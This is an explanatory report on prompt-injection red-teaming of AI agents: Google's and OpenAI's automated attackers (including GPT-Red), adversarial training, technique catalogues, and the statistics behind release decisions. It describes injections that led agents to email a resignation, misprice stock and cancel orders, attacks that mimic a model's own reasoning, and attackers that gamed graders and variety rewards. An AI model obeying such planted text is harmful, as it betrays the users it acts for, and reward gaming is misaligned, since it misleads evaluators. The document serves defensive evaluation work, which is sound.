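The other four were guardrails. A perplexity filter flagged text that a language model found improbable. Gemini reviewed the retrieved text and its own response. A separate model checked whether the response followed instructions in the retrieved text, and another judged whether the response made sense given the user's request alone. This last checker does not receive the retrieved text, so instructions planted there cannot reach it directly.

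Against attacks written for the undefended model, the warning worked much better than the other three prompt changes, which barely helped, and the guardrails had middling results. The perplexity filter was poorly suited to these attacks because two of the three attack methods produce ordinary prose. When the filter's threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

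The attackers then searched again with each defence in place. These adaptive attacks did at least as well as the earlier ones in 16 of the 24 pairings of eight defences with three attackers. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) lists Spotlighting and self-review among the defences that became much less effective.

In the other eight pairs, adapting made the attack less effective. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search a noisy signal while remaining open to attack, so texts developed on the undefended model worked better. A tester who ran only the adaptive search would have overrated the defence in those cases. It is safer to run both attacks and record the higher success rate.

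The warning was the most effective defense, limiting the adaptive TAP attack to a 10.8% success rate in the calendar scenario. But it is a crude rule because it also forbids sharing private information when the user wants to, such as when an office manager sends guests' phone numbers to a restaurant. The team also suspects that the warning and the classifiers fit this simple test too closely, because each attack needed only one extra tool call.

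### How Google turned attacks into training data

For Gemini 2.5, Google used its automated attackers to generate thousands of successful injections in varied conversations. To get examples of how Gemini should have responded, it ran Gemini with the warning in place and used the checker, which is given only the user's request and the response, to remove responses that still followed the injection. Training on the remaining responses taught Gemini to respond safely without either of these added defences. Google also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't need example responses.

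The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. The table shows the share of conversations in which each adaptive attack's best text succeeded.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
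| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which is the mean of the six drops in percentage points, but the drops were uneven. Training nearly eliminated the attacks that end in gibberish, but the success rate of TAP, which writes ordinary prose, fell by only about five points on the tool that was new to the model.

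Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in a fixed test than in the adaptive ones. The team replayed 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were absent from the training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

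Even the adaptive tests were partly familiar to the model, because the same attack programs had supplied the training data. The team acknowledges this and considers it impossible to quantify any protection against other kinds of attack. It also could not count on better models to solve the problem. Gemini's general abilities had improved greatly since early 2024 without a similar gain in resistance to injections, and models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to hijack.

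Adding the warning to the trained model cut TAP's success in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. Nearly all the protection in this scenario came from the warning, although training had made the model safer in other scenarios.

### Google Workspace and Gemini 4

By 2026, Google was using new attacks to improve several defences at once. Staff label every attack in the Workspace catalogue by its technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it. According to Gavish, software generates variants of these attacks, which Google uses to retrain the classifiers, refine the instructions for guardrails built on general-purpose language models, and harden Gemini itself. A tool called Simula has increased the output of synthetic examples by 75%.

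Google holds back some of the variants to test the retrained classifiers. If variants of the same catalogued attack appear in both the training and test data, the test will be too easy. Fomin's classifiers, for example, did much worse on unfamiliar datasets than on new samples from familiar ones. Withholding every variant of some attacks would be a stricter test. Gavish gives no success rates from the end-to-end runs in Gmail and Docs.

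Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report for a later model, treats model training, safeguards that run while the model answers, and monitoring after launch as separate mitigations. For cyber and weapons misuse, it also assesses what the safeguards cover separately from how well they withstand attack. The same distinction applies to injections, since a detector can be very hard to fool but not scan calendar invitations at all.

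### OpenAI's attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI had begun automating injection attacks by 2024. Earlier automated red-teaming struggled with these attacks because an attacker may want almost anything, from stolen data to a reply in the wrong language, and no single grader can recognise every kind of success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards* (2024) proposed generating a separate success test for each goal.

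In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that a language model trained by reinforcement learning drafted injections and tried them on a simulated copy of the agent. The attacker received the agent's actions and its full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, and could revise a draft several times before submitting it.

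In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used some strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

OpenAI trained the agent on the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to find weaknesses in its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions, and other safeguards around the model. The company gave no success rates for the attacks before or after the update. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

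### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of this idea. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as finding a document or building a web page. The training software chooses a place where an outsider's text could enter, for example the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to upload a password. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text. It can draft attacks, test them on the defender and study the results before submitting a final one.

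The scenario defines what counts as success. Code and judging models first check that GPT-Red changed only what a real outsider could change, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender then continues the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender has to resist the attack and finish the user's task, so it cannot succeed by refusing to work.

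As the defending models learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red's success rate dipped until it found another. Early attacks told the model to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the model's private reasoning, so the model treated the planted text as a conclusion it had already reached. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper, reports that this technique succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

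### People and a vending machine

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on an internal copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but its training alone does not explain the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without access to the target did about as well as the people, and it improved significantly once it could test drafts. The 13% may also understate what the contestants achieved together. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average attack success rates, and an average over individual attacks can be low even if somebody eventually succeeds in most scenarios. In the twelve-defence study, contestants as a group succeeded in every scenario used for the comparison with automated search. Wallace and colleagues also caution in a footnote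 that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

In one trial, GPT-Red attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The company Andon Labs had built the agent, which talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

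GPT-Red's messages contained false details that made them appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent apparently accepted these details without checking them. If so, a policy gate that checked the sender's real Slack account before any price change would have stopped the attack, regardless of the message's content. The result shows that practice on a simulation can carry over to a live product, but the test covered only one agent and three goals.

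GPT-Red's advantage also depended on how hard the target was. In ten scenarios that involved stealing data from a programming agent, an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red also broke harder ones.

### GPT-Red's limits

In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A model trained on those attacks would have learned little about others, so the team trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that had beaten one did not always work on the rest, which suggests that the attacker was adjusting to its opponent. The evidence that the finished GPT-Red uses varied attacks comes mostly from researchers reading the attacks rather than measuring their diversity.

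Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks about forbidden subjects. A low success rate in those areas could therefore reflect a weak attacker.

Some attacks appear to succeed by exploiting the grading. In one task, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The team says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. These cases inflate the success rate, and training on them could teach a model to refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal and found the model's normal abilities unaffected.

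### What the low failure rates measure

OpenAI's best-known result is that only one in 2,000 (0.05%) of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. In these attacks, someone prompting the model tries to override its standing instructions, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model resists indirect injections, such as one in a stranger's email to the office manager. GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% for indirect injections in the contest scenarios.

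The team also tested GPT-5.6 on material kept out of its training. It trained the model on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It withheld some datasets and all of agentic programming as well. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Labelling errors account for some of the failures, and the selection favoured difficult attacks, but the model still did far worse than the 0.05% would suggest.

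In the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol against an unfamiliar attacker, a single try succeeded 3.1% of the time. The attacks were fixed and had been written for other models, yet they did about as well as GPT-Red, which could practise on its target. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but the result is what one would expect if GPT-5.6 had become especially good at resisting GPT-Red.

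OpenAI's order of training supports the same conclusion. The company trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks only after it had finished training GPT-Red. GPT-Red could still revise a draft attack against the new model, but it was never trained against that model to learn its weaknesses. In the team's smaller experiments, attackers from later in training did better against nearly every version of the defender. Further training against GPT-5.6 would therefore probably raise GPT-Red's success rate, and the size of that increase would be more informative than the 0.05%.

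OpenAI's rerun of human attacks from the 2025 contest has a different weakness. None of the attacks truly succeeded against GPT-5.6, but people had written them for earlier models, so the test was static. A harder test would use a new attacker, human or automated, that has contributed nothing to the training data and can revise its attacks against the finished model.

### A hardened model behind untested filters

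These programmes test the models more than the guardrails around them. The main Gemini tests ran without the product's guardrails, and GPT-Red's contest exercise left out system-level protections. Both companies point out that real attackers would also face these protections. But an attacker developed without a detector has had no reason to learn to evade one. If a developer puts a detector in front of a model and replays GPT-Red's attacks, the detector may catch many that would have got past it with a few changes of wording.

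Training the model has an advantage over retraining a filter, because the model's resistance applies to everything it reads, including calendar invitations, attachments and stored notes that nobody connected to a detector. A developer who builds the office assistant on a hardened model gets this protection without extra work, but cannot test it with GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal so that criminals cannot use it.

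The developer would have to run a different automated attacker on the whole assistant, with its own mailbox, detector and policy gate in place. The search should use feedback from the whole system and count a success only when the salary emails reach an outside address. The developer should also search for attacks with the detector switched off and replay them on the whole system, since the Gemini tests showed that a search can stall on a defence that ready-made attacks get past. Any successful attacks can then become training examples for the detector, as long as the developer keeps a second attacker, built on a different method, for the release test.

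## What a red team's coverage can and cannot establish

Suppose the release test makes 300 attempts to get the salary emails out of the office assistant, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, n failures with no successes rule out success rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 attempts. The same rule applied to hours of bounty testing, and medical researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for such research, also includes the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for those effects. A red team that watches only for outgoing emails will count a leak through an image as a failed attack.

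An attack success rate of 1% would still be dangerous, because an attacker who made 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 5%, the team would need about 5,800 trials with no successful attacks.

### What the zero-failure bound covers

The bound depends on what the team counts as a trial. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 scenarios. Tries at the same scenario are not independent. If the team wants to know what share of scenarios an attacker can break in ten tries, it has only 30 trials, and the clean result rules out only shares above about 10%.

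Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to attacks chosen the same way as those in the test. Suppose the team picks its 300 attacks at random from a huge collection in which one wording in 10,000 gets past the guardrails. It will miss every such wording 97% of the time and correctly report a rate below 1%. An adaptive attacker can search for a wording that works and reuse it in every later email. The attacker's success rate could then approach 100% even though the team's statistics were correct. PIGuard's results in the twelve-defence study showed this gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

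A team can still apply the bound to an adaptive attacker by counting each complete search as one trial. If the attacker starts afresh in 300 scenarios, spends the full budget on each and breaks none, the team can say that this attacker breaks fewer than 1% of such scenarios, though a better attacker might break many more.

How strongly a failed search suggests that an assistant is robust depends on how often the same attacker breaks weak ones. Kaur (2026) works this out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose an attacker would break a weak assistant 90% of the time and a robust one 10% of the time. The attacker is nine times as likely to fail against the robust assistant, so one failed search cuts the odds that the assistant is weak by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark gives much weaker evidence about rare failures. If 520 prompts are used to distinguish a failure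 rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, a run with no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. Matching the single search would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures. The benchmark is quite informative about common failures, since 520 prompts with no failures cut the odds of a 1% rate, compared with 0.5%, by a factor of nearly fourteen.

Kaur's rates for the search are illustrative, and nobody knows the actual rates for a real red team. But a developer can roughly check one of them by running the attacker against the assistant with its guardrails off. If the attacker fails even then, the same attacker's failure against the finished product provides almost no evidence about the guardrails.

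### Coverage of techniques

A red team could make 10,000 attempts using one trick in different words, and the number of attempts wouldn't reveal the repetition. Technique coverage is meant to expose this. It is the share of known ways of building an injection that succeeded at least once for the red team. Measuring it requires a list of techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis published one, PIAtlas, in *SoK* (October 2026).

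PIAtlas sorts injections by how the text works on the model, not by where the text arrives or what the attacker wants. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each class changes a different part of the text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for obeying, the situation described, or the required form of the answer. A planted note saying that company policy requires a copy of every booking would probably belong to the class that changes the reason given for obeying.

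Damianakis and Psounis derived the six classes from the steps that might lead a model to act on a text, then compared them with attacks from 20 public datasets. They found that common agent benchmarks test only part of the space of attacks. They treat the claim that the six classes are complete as a hypothesis, which a new kind of attack could refute.

Leaving out a class matters because an attacker needs only one that works. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a system resists the best attacks from class c. If the red team tests only the classes in a set S, chosen from the full set C, then

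min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

The omission can therefore make the system look more robust than it is, but never less robust. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, the model resisted a general search in 60% of scenarios but resisted an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%.

AutoPI, the attack tool whose injections the two researchers replayed against policy gates, works through the sub-techniques listed in PIAtlas. In each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique, then revises the failed ones using a judge's diagnosis. The search stops at the first success or after 529 attempts. The researchers ran AutoPI and three other attack methods against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. They labelled the technique in each successful injection from its text alone, regardless of which technique the attacker had intended.

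Two of the rivals learn before the attack begins. Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner collects a library of strategies. The table gives the share of 949 scenarios that each attacker broke using the same amount of computing. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which the rivals had more than an equal share of computing.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
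|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the AutoPI sweep, but over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. AutoDojo, the third alternative, skipped the largest environment and covered 21 techniques. AutoPI broke more scenarios, but with a narrower range of attacks, when it refined one strong attack instead of sweeping its list of techniques.

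AutoPI's sweep has an advantage because it works through PIAtlas, the same list used to score it. The number of successful attacks also affects how many techniques can appear, and AutoPI had more successes than some rivals and fewer than others. When the researchers compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. A measure of variety that doesn't use PIAtlas gave mixed results, and PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios. AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied, but by less than the technique counts of 31 and 22 suggest.

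Technique coverage is awkward to use in a release test because it counts only techniques that succeed, so a very robust product and a weak red team can both produce a coverage of zero. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke only 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques. A developer can address this by measuring coverage with the guardrails off, to learn which techniques the attacker can make work, and then testing the same techniques with the guardrails on. Against Qwen, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques appeared in none of the sweep's successes, though some may have come late in the search. If the attacker has never made a technique work, its failure against the guarded assistant is weak evidence that the guardrails stop it.

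### Distinct vulnerabilities

A red team that tries every injection technique in email bodies still hasn't tested calendar invitations. The tool *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts routes through the agent. It maps which tools read outside text and which can change something, then tests combinations of a harmful result, an injection method and a place to plant the text. Each combination that succeeds at least once counts as a distinct vulnerability.

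One part of ASPIRE explores new combinations, and another follows up on promising ones. Follow-up alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests but found only 24 vulnerabilities, while exploration alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Together, they succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities.

The team then added three defences, one at a time, to an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The success rates are shares of all tests run, and the vulnerability counts cover both benchmarks.

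| Defence | Tests that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tests that succeeded, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed more vulnerabilities (18.8% against 12.5%). A developer who compared only success rates would have missed this difference, because a defence can lower the average by blocking many repetitions of a common attack without closing any route completely, while closing several rare routes can change the average only slightly.

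MELON and PIGuard differ by only six vulnerabilities, though, which could be chance. ASPIRE writes new tests for every run, so a vulnerability missing from the second run may still exist. In the office environment, tests surprisingly succeeded more often with Spotlighting (47.7%) than with no defence (35.4%). The team suggests that the markers around untrusted text helped the model parse the injection, but the two figures come from different tests, which could also explain the gap.

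A developer may learn more from which entry points and tools ASPIRE reached than from its success rate. It found working attacks through all 27 places where outside text could enter, including the title of an otherwise empty chat channel. But it triggered only 52 of the 90 tools that change something, because many of the other 38 require several earlier steps. Those 38 tools are untested, so they can't be assumed safe.

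He and colleagues also report that older attack tools almost completely failed where ASPIRE succeeded. VeriGrey, for example, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash. But the older tools had to pursue fixed goals during fixed user requests, while ASPIRE could choose both. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), mostly from Microsoft Research, object to such comparisons. They argue that what an attack success rate measures depends on the attacker's goals and constraints and on how testers define success and combine repeated tries. Comparing rates with different definitions is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. The gap between ASPIRE and VeriGrey shows that being able to choose goals and requests exposes many more weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much better ASPIRE would be at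 VeriGrey's task.

### A larger collection that trained a weaker defence

Repetitive attacks can also weaken a defence that trains on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

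The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 test scenarios, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried.

The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. A tool tends to reuse a trick that works, so the model trains on thousands of rewordings of a few attacks. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, had already warned that attackers learn to game such rewards. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer gamed them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

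Forty scenarios is a small test. If the two results came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight scenarios about one time in ten. The team had also chosen scenarios in which simple attacks already worked on the untrained model, so neither rate estimates how often attacks would succeed in general. Different tools generated the two collections, so they differed in more than variety. However, Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result, in which adding attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training data raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

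The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Adaptive attackers with around 250 tries succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 scenarios on the three models tested this way. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more harmless tasks than the original. Since PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training method, this result alone can't show how much the variety of attacks helped.

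### A release decision for the office assistant

The UK AI Security Institute's principles begin with a requirement, so the developer should set a limit on successful attacks before seeing any results. No test can prove that planted text will never make the office assistant message someone the manager has not approved. The developer might instead require evidence, at 95% confidence, that the red team's best attacker succeeds in fewer than 1% of scenarios when given 100 tries at each. If no attack succeeds, this requires 300 scenarios and up to 30,000 runs.

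The AI Security Institute also divides the planned safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop someone who already has access. For the assistant, these are the detector and the policy gate. Access safeguards keep attackers out, for example by hiding mail from unknown senders until the manager opens it. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective, for example by making someone responsible for retests.

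After the campaign, the developer might have a record like this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker access | Can send emails and invitations and edit one web page; sees the detector's verdict and every tool call |
| Attempts | Up to 100 in each of 300 scenarios, revised after every failure |
| Surfaces | Email bodies, attachments, calendar invitations, web pages |
| Techniques | All 34 in PIAtlas tried; 26 worked with the guardrails off |
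| Successes | 2 of 300 scenarios, both through calendar invitations |
| False positives | 45 of 10,000 harmless emails flagged; 9 of 300 ordinary tasks blocked |
| Version tested | Model and settings, instructions, detector and threshold, gate rules, tool permissions |

The assistant fails the requirement because the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 2.1%, above the 1% allowed, even though the observed rate was 0.67% (two successes in 300). The logs also show that the assistant created an invitation listing the stranger as a guest, the calendar emailed the details to all guests, and the gate did not treat this as an outgoing message. A stranger who found this route could use it on every company with the same assistant. This fault should block the release even if the average success rate were far lower.

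The developer can extend the gate to invitations, or release the assistant without permission to create them. Replaying the two successful attacks would then show only that the repair stops those two. A proper retest needs a fresh search against the repaired gate, in new scenarios, because the team has adjusted the assistant to the old ones. If no attack succeeds in any of 300 new scenarios, the team can conclude that this attacker, with this access and 100 tries, breaks fewer than 1% of scenarios like those tested. It can't conclude that prompt injection does not work on the assistant.

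Some findings should block the release even if no attack succeeded. One is that nobody tested a surface the assistant reads, such as its own stored notes. Another is that the red team rarely succeeded even with the guardrails off. A third is that the tested version differs from the version to be released, because the results then apply to a different product. The eight techniques that never worked need not block the release, but the record should list them as untested in practice.

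The developer also needs to set a separate limit on false positives. In the invented record, the detector flags 0.45% of harmless emails, and the guardrails together block 3% of ordinary tasks. The developer has to decide whether office managers would tolerate these interruptions or start approving every warning without reading it. Loosening the detector's threshold to reduce the interruptions would change the system the red team attacked, so the team would have to repeat the attack.

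The developer's staff choose the scenarios and define success, and they may be under pressure to release on time. The AI Security Institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered. For the office assistant, an outside reviewer could start with the list of surfaces, since no one could tell from the success rate that one was missing.

### When the results expire

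A new model requires a full new campaign, and so does a change to the assistant's standing instructions that affects how it treats outside text. Testers need to plant injections in any new data source. A new permission requires tests from every existing source, since old injections may now do more harm. After a change to a gate rule, testers can concentrate on the actions the rule controls. For small changes elsewhere, the fixed regression tests may be enough.

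Even the sampling settings affect a red team's results. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, barely affected the average success rate of a single jailbreak attempt except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed how success was distributed across prompts. An attacker's chance of success over many tries can therefore change while the single-try rate stays the same.

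Results can also go out of date when the product hasn't changed. Nassi (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, reports that injections that stay dormant until a later condition is met succeeded in 43–83% of trials on nine released agents, compared with at most 3% for plain commands. Existing detectors handled the dormant injections poorly. A red team that had tested only injections meant to work immediately would have to test again. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* adds that stronger models write more complex injections, so an attacker can improve by switching to a newer model. An approval should therefore have an expiry date and a list of changes that end it early.

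A red team's attack tools also become outdated. In the ASPIRE team's tests on AgentDojo, VeriGrey succeeded 67.8% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but almost never against Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a developer upgrades the assistant's model and reruns an old attack tool, the success rate could fall to zero even though newer attacks still work. Before trusting a retest in which every attack fails, the team should check that its tool can still break the upgraded assistant with the guardrails off. If it can't, the team needs a stronger tool to test the guardrails.
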